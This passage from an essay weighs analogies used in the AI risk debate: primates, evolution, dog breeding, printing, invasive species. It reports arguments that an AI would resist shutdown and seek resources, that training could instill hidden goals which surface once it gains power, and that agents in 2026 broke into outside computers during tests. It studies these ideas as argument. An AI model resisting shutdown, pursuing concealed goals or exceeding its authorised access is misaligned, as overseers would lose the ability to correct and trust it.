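4. Their goals will conflict with what humans want, because human desires are complicated and developers lack adequate tools for shaping an AI's goals.
5. These AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Only the statement about human dominance comes from the history of animals. That history also gives some support to the last step, because it shows what superior intelligence once made possible. It offers no evidence about whether people will build superhuman AI, and very little about what goals such an AI would have. People who find the gorilla comparison obviously right have usually already accepted those middle steps.

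Ngo ranks the four claims in his argument by how confident he is in each, assuming the earlier steps are true. He is most confident that people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, then that misaligned agents would gain control, then that the AIs' goals would be misaligned, and least confident that the AIs would be agents with large-scale goals. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives these claims probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, in that order. The chance that all four are true is about 30%. If the same person lowers the last probability to 10%, the result falls to about 5%. Much of the dispute can therefore come from whether AIs will be such agents, which the comparison with gorillas can't settle.

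Russell uses other primates to answer a narrower objection, that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. He replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by the same reasoning humans would not be smarter than chimpanzees. Even so, he writes, chimpanzees survive "only because we deign to allow it".

AI Impacts quotes a similar reply from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to people who expect to turn off a dangerous AI. He asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never flicked humanity's off switch, though they had reasons to. His answer was that humans could see threats coming and plan around them.

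### Whether intelligence explains human power

Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't rule them, a point AI Impacts lists among its own counterarguments. A comment in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that lions and leopards kill chimpanzees fairly often. If smarter animals generally dominated, we would expect each species to have some control over less intelligent ones. Only humans dominate other species so dramatically, and something more specific than intelligence may explain why.

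Culture is the explanation usually proposed for human power. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take Alice a whole day, while Bob can buy drinks shipped from other continents. Bob's power comes from what many generations discovered, shared and saved, and from his ability to coordinate with many other people. So an AI that is merely as intelligent as a human should not be expected to achieve much more by itself than Alice did.

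In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and technology that accumulates. He argues that acquiring these was a step from zero to one that "cannot be repeated". An AI might be far better than humans at using language and technology, but its advantage over humans could not be the same kind as humans' advantage over chimpanzees, because humans already have both.

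This is a serious objection to the analogy, but a weaker one to its conclusion. Chimpanzees never had human libraries, whereas language models train on vast amounts of human writing. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, so correcting the mistake might leave them in an even stronger position. Her better point is that power in a modern society also depends on rights, money, allies and a job that others take seriously, all of which people can withhold from AIs, at least for a while.

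Grace also doubts that a somewhat superhuman AI could outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century. But a developer with enough computers can run many copies of the same AI, and a large group of copies is more comparable to a large project's workforce than one genius is. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, argues for this reason that AIs would be a problem even if their abilities were roughly the same as humans'. The comparison would then be between two populations, and it would depend on how many AIs people run and what they let them do.

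### Whether an AI would want control

Humans and gorillas both evolved by natural selection, which tends to favor creatures that compete for resources and status. Boudry and Friederich, in their paper also titled *The Selfish Machine*, observe that aliens, if they exist, may well have evolved the same way, which would explain why a superior species might want to dominate us. An AI doesn't share this origin, and equally intelligent beings can want entirely different things, or not much.

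Ngo concedes much of this. He writes that human success came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as from intelligence, and he worries that his claims about the goals of AGIs may rely too much on thinking of them as people. He adds that nobody has a clear way to reason about generally intelligent systems without doing so.

Russell replies that even without human drives, a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the objective afterward. It may also seek money, computing power or information because these would help it achieve the objective. Researchers call this *instrumental convergence*, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. If Russell is right, leaving out ambition and jealousy isn't enough to make a powerful AI safe.

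Grace questions whether AIs will pursue their objectives with that kind of consistency. Russell's reasoning works best for a *utility maximizer*, a system that always does whatever it expects to produce the most of what it values. Many useful systems could be much less consistent than this. A thermostat steers a room toward 68 degrees without acquiring resources to improve its chances. Grace can also imagine a program that reliably tidies a house through a huge number of learned reflexes but might never look for new ways to get the house tidied. An AI might also care only about the next hour, in which case seizing the planet would not be worthwhile.

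Customers have some reason to prefer limited systems of this kind, since an employee who follows the rules is often easier to work with than one who pursues the company's success in unforeseen ways. But they also have reasons to want systems that work more independently. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* an AI that completes tasks lasting days or weeks autonomously, as a smart employee would. Such a system has to keep to an objective for a long time and work around obstacles. That brings it closer to the kind of agent that Russell's argument is about, though it doesn't make the system a utility maximizer.

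Gorillas also did not build humans, whereas humans are building AI. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) treats this difference as making the AI case worse, since the common ancestors of gorillas and humans produced their superiors by accident and humans would do it deliberately. The difference could equally be reassuring to the extent that builders can control an AI's goals, since gorillas had no say in what humans became.

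### Training compared with evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". The AI would not have to hate anyone for this to happen. Humans have treated many animals this way because they wanted the land the animals lived on.

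The book extends the primate argument with an account of where the wrong goals would come from. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success alone, but it produced creatures who enjoy sex and invented condoms. Their desires led to offspring in the environment where those desires evolved, but once technology let people satisfy them without having children, people did so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of AI. Training would produce a system that behaves well during training because of goals that nobody chose, and those goals could lead it to behave differently once it had more power and options.

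The comparison depends on how training works. In a method called *gradient descent*, developers give the model a batch of text, measure how wrong its predictions are, calculate whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjust them all slightly in that direction. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Natural selection also adjusts inner workings according to their outward results, but it works through random mutations in a genome, which in turn builds a brain.

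Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these processes differ, but in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that the differences make matters worse. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, so evolution had to find simple solutions. Our ancestors did better if they looked like good friends, and a simple way to make them look that way was through genes that made them real friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so training relies less on such shortcuts. Just as a model can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk, it could learn to predict what a friend would say without becoming one.

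The argument is ingenious, but it supports less confidence than Yudkowsky and Soares have. They write that biologists are still exploring guesses about how traits like friendship evolved. That is a good reason to doubt that training will reproduce human kindness by accident, but if nobody knows what causes kindness, we can't rule out that training could produce it in another way.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* replies that training is closer to breeding dogs than to natural selection. Developers decide what text a model learns from and which behavior to reward, just as breeders decide how dogs live and which ones have puppies. Dogs have lower stress hormone levels than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and the breeds that attack people are mostly those bred for aggression. The essay argues that training should work even better than breeding because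 it changes every parameter deliberately instead of waiting for lucky mutations, and because a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent a complex idea such as human welfare.

The essay admits that a model can understand what its developers want without sharing that goal. It also points out that a superintelligent dog might not be a good ruler, because the dog could replace humanity with owners who had more time to play.

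In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope argues against a related prediction, that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while its good behavior fails to keep up. People who expect this cite how quickly humans went from stone tools to rockets. Pope argues that this leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. The animals of one generation together take many billions of learning steps during their lives, but nearly all of what they learn dies with them. Human culture let people pass on an enormous amount of learning that would otherwise have been lost. AI training doesn't discard its results every generation, so it has no comparable loss to fix.

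A reader's reply to *The evolution argument sucks* defends the evolution comparison against the point about who is in charge. It argues that gradient descent has no goals either, and compares AI developers to an alien who seeded the Earth with its first replicating molecule four billion years ago. The alien's intentions would hardly matter now. But the alien left, while developers examine a model during training, change what they reward and start again if they dislike the result, which makes them much more like breeders.

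The evolution comparison shows that a process can select hard for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Dog breeding shows that deliberate selection can go well, at least when the animal is less intelligent than the breeder. We can't tell from either case whether motives that developers instill in a weak system would last as the system became much stronger than its developers. The selective-breeding essay says that only research on actual models can settle such questions. It mentions *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated ways, an effect with no obvious counterpart in dogs.

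### The four analogies applied to AI in 2026

Current systems fit some of these comparisons better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that in 2026 their agents broke into outside organizations' computers during security tests. This is relevant to whether AIs act against human wishes, but the companies stopped the activity, whereas gorillas could not have stopped humans.

| Analogy | Feature it relies on | Do AI systems show it in 2026? | What follows if they do |
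|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | One technology can threaten everyone, and rivals build it anyway | Rivals are building it; experts disagree about whether it threatens everyone | One developer's restraint achieves little unless its rivals agree to the same |
| Pandemics | A harm copies itself faster than people can respond | Partly: software copies quickly, but people still decide to run most of the copies | Prevention and early detection are worth more than plans to clean up afterward |
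| Invasive species | A newcomer without natural checks spreads beyond recall | Partly: nobody can recall published models, but the most capable ones need costly hardware | Developers should treat the release of a model as irreversible |
| Other primates | A more capable species with its own goals decides the fate of a less capable one | Partly: AIs surpass people at some tasks and sometimes act against their wishes, but people still control the hardware | Human survival would depend on what the AIs want, so developers need to get that right beforehand |

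## Whether an analogy can count as an argument

Each of these comparisons, like those to electricity and calculators, fits AI in some respects and fails in others. Some people conclude that both camps should stop arguing by analogy and discuss AI directly.

In 2024, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, listed ten comparisons from the debate over AI risk, including Russell's superior alien species, an engineered virus, the sorcerer's apprentice, and an octopus whose mind people must guess at by studying sea snails. Barnett argues that such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AIs will behave, yet give listeners the impression that the speaker has a specific, credible model of AI, when often nobody has one. He thinks this happens even when the speaker doesn't intend it.

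One of Barnett's examples comes from Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk. On a podcast, she repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear its owner's face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. One chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature can turn on its owner. Showing that an AI is likely to do so would require a reason to think AIs are more like chimpanzees than like dogs, and the comparison doesn't supply one.

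Barnett raises the same problem about evolution. Someone who wants to know what training does to a mind could compare it with natural selection, but also with what one person learns in a lifetime. On the example of condoms, he quotes Quintin Pope, who argues that modern humans are a different system from humans on the savanna because they grew up in the modern world and learned from it. People who say that humans "trained" on the savanna now misbehave in the modern world treat the two as one system that changed environments.

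Barnett also accuses people worried about AI risk of a double standard. Cotra objected to comparing AI to Google Maps because programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas nobody writes an AI's behavior line by line. Barnett agrees with her, but asks that people examine the comparison to chimpanzees just as strictly. Unlike AIs, chimpanzees did not learn from human writing and were not selected by a company for being helpful.

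Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2008. He wrote that things can look alike on the surface but have quite different causes, and that one difference in internal structure can cancel any number of similarities. By that standard, his own comparison between training and evolution needs a lot of support. He and Soares do discuss the differences between the two, though critics such as Pope think they draw the wrong lesson.

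### Replies to Barnett

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, replied that Barnett should have criticized particular uses of the analogies, not the analogies themselves. He argued that future AI will be like aliens in some ways and like domesticated animals in others, so either comparison can help or mislead, depending on the point. Byrnes judges an analogy by whether the speaker uses it to make one specific point or just to set a mood. He opened a physics textbook at random and found electromagnetic fields compared to shaking strings, a comparison that isn't refuted by listing the ways fields differ from strings.

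Psychologists who study analogy would mostly agree. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines it as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. By this definition, an AI can be like a chimpanzee in the way Cotra had in mind without physically resembling one.

Byrnes concedes that people who make a valid point with an analogy usually also choose words that set a mood in their favor. The chimpanzee analogy does both. Its point is that gentle behavior in a weak creature doesn't guarantee gentle behavior in a strong one. The golden retriever shows that a strong creature can be gentle, but it doesn't refute this point. The detail of the torn-off face adds nothing to the argument, though it is probably what most listeners remember.

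Several readers replied more broadly that nobody can think about a new thing without comparing it to something familiar. (The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has defended this view at book length.) One reader applied this to Barnett, who had ended with his own picture of the future, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill roles much like human ones and befriend hundreds of millions of people. The reader objected that this sounds reassuring only because it makes us think of children. If Barnett had begun with opaque alien minds, the reader said, the prediction that they would be everywhere and befriend everyone would have sounded sinister. Barnett answered that he had offered the passage as a picture, not an argument.

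Another reader attacked his claim that the picture was a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends". Extrapolation is also a comparison, since it assumes that the coming years will resemble the last few, but it is harder to recognize as one. When someone says that AI is like a chimpanzee, opponents can more easily see which comparison to dispute.

These replies are right about how people get ideas, but they do little to weaken Barnett's position, because where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. He accepts analogies for explaining a concept or conveying a picture, and objects when an argument depends on them. But his remedy, to use "detailed object-level arguments" instead, is harder to follow than it sounds. Nobody has observed an AI much more capable than humans, so even a detailed argument about one must take its premises from something people have observed, such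 as current language models, animals or companies. Someone who reasons from current models has also chosen a source, and may trust it too much because it seems obviously relevant.

So people will keep reasoning from known cases to AI, and they need a way to tell when a case supports a conclusion. Philosophers of science have long worked on this problem, mostly with examples from physics and biology.

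### Why counting similarities doesn't work

Having more in common doesn't always make it safer to infer that two things share something else, because the similarities may be irrelevant to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) includes an example. "Has the same color as" obeys the same logical rules among swans as "is the same length as" does among lines. For instance, if one swan matches a second in color and the second matches a third, then the first matches the third, and the same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same color are often found in groups, but we shouldn't conclude that lines of the same length are too, because these logical rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

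A similarity can even count against an analogy's conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a more careful method in 1966. She listed the features of the source in one column and those of the target in another, then sorted them using terms from John Maynard Keynes's work on probability. The known similarities are the *positive analogy* and the known differences are the *negative analogy*. The *neutral analogy* consists of features of the source that nobody has yet been able to compare with the target. Any new inference about the target comes from this last group, because the other features have already been compared.

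The rows of Hesse's table show resemblances between the source and the target, and the columns show causal relations within each. She required the shared features to be causally related, in the source, to the feature someone wants to infer. She also ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack something essential to that relation. In the early 19th century, physicists treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hot places to cold ones like a fluid. Later experiments showed that heat can turn into work and back, so its quantity is not fixed. A fluid's quantity is fixed, and this was central to the theory of how fluids flow, so the analogy failed even though heat still flowed from hot to cold.

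Hesse's conditions may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Laboratory electricity was also attracted to pointed metal, so he guessed that lightning would be too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve features and this attraction. But he concluded "Let the experiment be made," treating the list as a reason to test his guess rather than to believe it.

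### What Bartha and Norton require

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, kept Hesse's two columns but loosened her rules. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he proposes that a good argument from analogy must state a clear relationship that could hold more generally. First, the person arguing must say how the shared features are connected in the source to the feature they want to infer. The connection can be a mathematical proof or a strong correlation as well as a cause. Second, there must be no known difference that would break that connection in the target.

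A line of British court cases shows how this works. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who was made ill by a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. Courts extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They would not extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine it and knew about the defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but that made no difference to the outcome, because liability depended on whether the injured person could have checked for the danger.

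Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, turns the two conditions into steps:

1. Find the features of the source without which the connection would not hold. Bartha calls these the critical factors.
2. Find the corresponding features of the target.
3. Check that at least one of them is known to be present in the target.
4. Check that none of them is known to be absent.

An argument that passes Bartha's test shows that its conclusion is a serious possibility worth investigating, but not that it is probable. This low standard is about right for analogies. As Easwaran observes in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, they are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments, and people typically use them in fields they don't yet understand well. But much of the debate over AI risk is about probability. Two people who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 30% may already agree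 that it deserves investigation, and an analogy that passes the test gives neither of them a reason to change their estimate.

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that any general rules of this kind can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that an analogy supports a conclusion only when a particular fact about both things justifies the inference. His first example is Galileo, who in 1610 pointed a telescope at the moon and saw bright points appear just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then merged with it, as sunlit mountain peaks do at dawn on Earth. Galileo concluded that the moon had mountains and calculated that the highest rose about four miles.

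Norton argues that Galileo's argument depended little on the resemblance between the earth and the moon. Galileo relied on the facts that sunlight travels in straight lines and that solid objects cast shadows, on the moon as on the earth. Instead of the earth, he could have used a person's head turning toward a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit first. Other resemblances had no such facts to support them. The dark areas of the moon look like seas but hold no water, and the lines observers saw on Mars looked like canals but were not.

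On this view, a person who doubts an analogy should investigate the fact that is supposed to justify it instead of weighing similarities. Engineers treat analogies this way. According to the Reynolds analogy, for example, the same process causes a fluid moving through a pipe to lose heat to the walls and to be slowed by friction. If so, engineers can measure the friction and use it to calculate the heat loss, which is harder to measure. They tested the analogy and found that it fails for smooth flow and for turbulent liquids, and is a rough approximation for turbulent gases.

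Bartha agrees that Norton's account fits Galileo but thinks it rules out too much. When people first study something, they are often still trying to discover the fact that would justify the inference. Some 19th-century physicists suggested that atoms give off light much as a tuning fork gives off sound, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. This was a sensible thing to look for, even though they had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks and the idea eventually failed.

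Bartha and Norton can both be right if they are answering different questions. Bartha's test is suited to deciding which comparisons deserve study, and Norton's to deciding which deserve belief. The gorilla comparison does well on Bartha's test but poorly on Norton's. To support a prediction about AI, it would need a fact like "the more intelligent of two species ends up in control", and the elephants and moths discussed earlier show that this is not generally true. Using the comparison as more than a warning would require a narrower fact that holds for humans, gorillas and AIs alike.

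### A worked test: can people correct AI after releasing it?

The printing press seems to support the claim that people can correct AI after they release it, since people have lived with bad books for centuries and fixed many of them. But some invasive species have proved impossible to remove, which seems to refute the claim.

#### The printing press

In 1631 the royal printers in London left the word "not" out of a commandment, producing a Bible that told readers to commit adultery. The authorities fined the printers and recalled the copies, and later editions included the word. A few faulty copies survive harmlessly in collections.

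People could correct this mistake because printers controlled the making of new copies and readers wanted the right text. Most importantly, a faulty Bible caused no harm until someone read it and acted on it, and it could not interfere with the printers as they prepared a new edition.

The connection holds only for printed mistakes that nobody wants. Cowen's examples, the writings of Lenin and Hitler, spread because many readers wanted them, and no corrected edition would have helped.

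How well an AI matches these features depends on how its developer releases it. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can replace it for every user at once, which no printer could do with a book. If the developer publishes the parameters, the model is more like a book that has already been sold. The developer can publish a better version, but anyone can keep the faulty one, and a person who wants help with a weapon may well prefer to.

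The connection fails because some AI systems act while no one is reading their output. An agent that works on a task for hours takes many steps that no person has approved, as the agents that broke into other organizations' computers in 2026 did. So the most important critical factor, that a faulty copy does nothing while people prepare the correction, is known to be absent.

The analogy with the printing press therefore supports a narrower claim, that people can probably correct a fault after release if nobody wants the fault and the system does nothing until a person acts on its answers. The analogy fails for agents, but this doesn't show that people can't correct them. The companies did stop those agents in 2026. Anyone who expects such corrections to keep working needs evidence from AI, not from the history of printing.

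#### Invasive species

In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for hunting. Within decades their descendants had spread across much of Australia. People tried fences and poison, and in 1950 scientists released a virus that at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected. The rabbit population recovered as the survivors passed on their resistance.

The rabbits were so hard to remove because killing almost all of them was not enough. Nobody can find every rabbit, and those that remain multiply without anyone's help. If a campaign kills 99% of a million rabbits, the remaining 10,000 need to double fewer than seven times to become a million again. If they double once a year, that takes less than seven years.

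People have eradicated invasive species where the first factor is missing. They cleared the rats from South Georgia, an island in the South Atlantic, by dropping poisoned bait from helicopters over all the ground where rats could live. So release isn't always permanent, even for invasive species.

An AI model that runs only on its developer's computers has neither critical factor, as long as nobody steals it. A model with published parameters has the first, since nobody can recall the copies, but not the second, since the copies don't multiply unless people make more. So the comparison does not support the claim that a released model will spread by itself.

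The rabbit analogy does support the claim that publishing a model is irreversible, because that claim depends only on the first factor. Whether the second factor could appear in future is an open question, so it belongs to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy. Researchers can investigate it directly by telling an agent in an isolated network to copy itself to new machines and recording which steps it completes.

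| Question | Printed book | Rabbits in Australia | Model run only by its developer | Model with published parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes new copies? | Printers | The rabbits | The developer | Anyone who has a copy |
| Can anyone remove every copy? | Rarely | No | Yes, unless someone steals it | No |
| Does a faulty copy act on its own before people correct it? | No | Yes | Yes, if it is an agent | Yes, if it is an agent |
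| Do the remaining copies multiply without help? | No | Yes | No | Not at present |

The two analogies depend on the same few questions, even though they looked like opposites. People can correct a release if they can reach all the copies, or if the copies they miss do little harm and don't multiply. Comparing AI to the press or to rabbits doesn't establish which of these conditions a given AI system meets. Whether people can correct AI after release therefore depends on the system. They can correct a chatbot that runs on a company's own computers, but it is much more doubtful that they can correct a capable agent whose parameters anyone can download.

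### Comparing many analogies at once

A person can also compare several analogies instead of testing one closely. The researcher Kevin Kohler did this in the comparison mentioned earlier, which covers seven analogies for AI, namely aliens, the brain, climate change, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the neocortex (the brain's outer layer) and nuclear fission. He lists how each resembles AI and how it differs. He doesn't recommend any of them. He argues that relying on one analogy leads to blind spots and overconfidence, and that using several helps people explore a future nobody has a good model for.

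The lists do include points that a person attached to one comparison might miss. Someone who thinks of AI as the new electricity will find that electric current has no goals and was well understood when it spread, while developers understand large AI models poorly and are giving them more autonomy. Someone who wants an international inspectorate for AI, like the one for nuclear technology, will find a reason for hope, since both technologies depend on supplies that few producers control (enriched uranium and advanced chips). They will also find a reason for doubt, since nuclear weapons have remained hard to build for decades, while any given level of AI ability soon becomes cheaper to reach.

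But a list of features is not an argument, because it doesn't tell us which features matter. One of Kohler's differences is that AI companies often offer a free version, whereas nobody gives away electricity. This matters to how quickly people will adopt AI, but not to whether they will lose control of it. An electric current's lack of goals matters much more to the question of control than to the question of productivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of Hesse that nobody can judge which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is meant to show. Adding up the similarities across all seven analogies would repeat the mistake about the swans on a larger scale.

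Comparing several analogies doesn't remove Barnett's worry about selection either. Somebody has to choose the seven, and a different seven could give a different impression. Kohler's leave out the printing press, pandemics, invasive species and other primates, which optimists and pessimists rely on heavily in their arguments. One of Barnett's readers suggested a smaller remedy that handles this better. A person who offers an analogy should also name a plausible rival and explain why theirs fits better, or where AI falls between the two. Cotra, for example, would have to address the comparison with golden retrievers. The explanation would have to mention some fact about AI, which is what Barnett wanted.

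Kohler's work is most useful as a checklist at the start of a test like the one above. It lists possible critical factors, and then someone has to state a claim, work out which of those factors the claim depends on, and check them.

He also found a case in which the historical account behind the analogy was doubtful. During the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results on nuclear fission secret. In a popular account, their silence about graphite led Germany to build its reactors around heavy water, which crippled its program. People have cited this as a reason for secrecy in AI research. But a later study of German records found that a German physicist had worked out the problem with graphite and told the army how to solve it, and that the army chose heavy water mainly for economic reasons. If that is right, the secrecy didn't cause Germany's choice,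 and the argument fails however closely AI resembles atomic physics.

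## Historical episodes that both sides claim

People disagree about the facts of the graphite story, but they can draw opposite lessons even from an episode whose facts they agree on, because they judge it differently. They may differ on whether to count near misses as well as disasters, whether to credit a good outcome to planning or luck, whether to judge the result after ten years or two hundred, and whether to look at the average person or at those who lost. These differences explain most of the disagreement over the printing press, nuclear weapons, the Y2K computer bug and the first experiments in genetic engineering.

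### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. By 1500 printers had set up presses in about 200 European cities, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds.

Economists long found no trace of the printing press's economic effects in figures for whole economies. In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), Dittmar compared cities instead and found that those with a press by 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar ones. They had grown no faster before the presses arrived, which is evidence against the possibility that printers simply chose towns that were about to boom.

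He also checked the result using distance from Mainz. The method of casting type was a trade secret, and the men who knew it spread from there, so towns near Mainz tended to get presses early whatever their prospects. This comparison gave an even larger effect. When he used distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg instead, he found no significant effect. Ports gained most, probably because their merchants could use printed manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and currency exchange.

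Printing's effect on literacy is harder to establish. According to Brewminate's *The Growth of Literacy in Western Europe from 1500 to 1800*, very few people could read and write in 1500, but most adults in northwestern Europe could by 1800. Cheap books may have helped people learn to read, or more readers may have made it worthwhile to print more books. Buringh and van Zanden's *Charting the “Rise of the West”* (2009) attributes the rise in book production after 1450 to both lower prices and higher literacy. Its literacy estimates can't separate the two because, according to Baselight's *Charting The “Rise Of The West”*, they were calculated from the number of books bought per head, using book prices and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. The estimates are therefore partly circular as evidence that printing spread literacy.

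The alarming reading of the printing press relies on what people printed. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. The split between Protestants and Catholics led to more than a century of wars. In the Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, parts of northeastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their population.

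Printers also spread the *Malleus maleficarum*, a 1487 handbook in which the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer told magistrates how to find, interrogate and convict witches. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries without hunting them on a large scale. Between 1450 and 1750, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them.

In records from 553 Central European cities, the odds that a city would hold its first witch trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued nearly three editions of the handbook in the previous ten years instead of one. The link is modest, and cities near the presses that printed the handbook were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. Trials in neighboring towns seem to have mattered more. Still, local demand for witch-hunting doesn't explain the pattern well, since only five of the nine cities that printed the handbook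 held trials of their own.

Dittmar's figures complicate the optimists' usual view that the printing press looks better when judged over a longer period. In a simple comparison, print cities grew about 20 percentage points more than other cities between 1500 and 1600, but only 7 points more between 1500 and 1800. In Germany they grew more slowly than other cities over the whole period, largely because of the Thirty Years' War. Dittmar does not treat the war as an outside shock, because printers had helped spread the Reformation that led to it. Once he adjusts for other differences between cities, the advantage lasts, and by 1800 the early print cities were about 35% larger than we would otherwise expect.

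Averages also obscure the people harmed by the change. Soldiers killed some 20,000 people in the German city of Magdeburg in 1631, and later growth elsewhere did not help them. The Industrial Revolution raises the same problem, since many workers waited decades for higher wages. City growth is also an awkward measure of welfare. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of the time, so they grew by attracting migrants. Their growth is therefore clearer evidence that people wanted to move there than that they lived well.

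Evidence could help resolve part of this dispute. The reassuring reading would be stronger if historians showed that Europe would have had much the same wars without printing. The Hussite wars in Bohemia ended in the 1430s, before the printing press, so religious wars didn't require one. The alarming reading would be stronger if print cities had grown mainly at the expense of their neighbors, though Dittmar reports evidence against this. But whether to judge the press by the 1630s or by the 1900s is a choice about whose lives to count, which further evidence can't settle.

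### Cowen's lesson and Alexander's reply

Tyler Cowen accepts both halves of this history. In his Marginal Revolution essay, he takes from it a "radical agnosticism", meaning that every specific forecast about AI, including extinction, is unlikely to come true. He distrusts long arguments about the future because destruction is easier to describe than a future in which things keep working, so people become more pessimistic the longer they argue. He still supports alignment work and has funded some of it.

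Scott Alexander, a blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%, replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He objects to reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argues, the situation would be radically uncertain, but nobody would infer that it was safe. He doesn't dispute anything Cowen says about printing.

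Alexander then looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay and considers three that Cowen might be making. The first is that inventions have almost never killed everyone, so we should assume that AI won't. Alexander answers that more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, which suggests the opposite, and that Cowen gives no reason to prefer one record to the other. The second is that extinction is only one of 100 possible futures. Alexander replies that a person can make any outcome look improbable by dividing the alternatives more finely. The aliens might come to trade, to study us or to preach, but adding to this list doesn't make them any less likely to attack. The third is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander responds by recalling doctors who dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus could spread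 between people because no study had yet shown it.

I think Alexander is right about the inference, but he is less careful with his own rule that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. That number also depends on how we divide the possibilities. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will kill most people but not everyone" can't both have a 50% chance if there is any chance of a good outcome.

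He also mostly doesn't address Cowen's best argument. Cowen imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the stable period most Americans grew up in is ending anyway. This answers people who want to keep the world as it is. But it doesn't show how fast to build AI or how much to test it first, because a society can still choose how carefully to act when change is unavoidable.

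The long-term social changes that Cowen says nobody can predict are different from the dangers he wants people to stop worrying about. A participant in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing how nuclear power will change society. Similarly, a printer in 1450 could have predicted that a badly mixed alloy would make bad type, even though nobody could have foreseen the Reformation. If the danger from AI lies in how a particular system behaves soon after its developers build it, ignorance about the next two centuries is a weak reason to dismiss that danger.

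### Nuclear weapons

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Nine have it today, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. An optimist can fairly say that for 81 years bitter enemies have lived with a technology that could destroy civilization, and that deterrence, treaties and a taboo against using it have worked.

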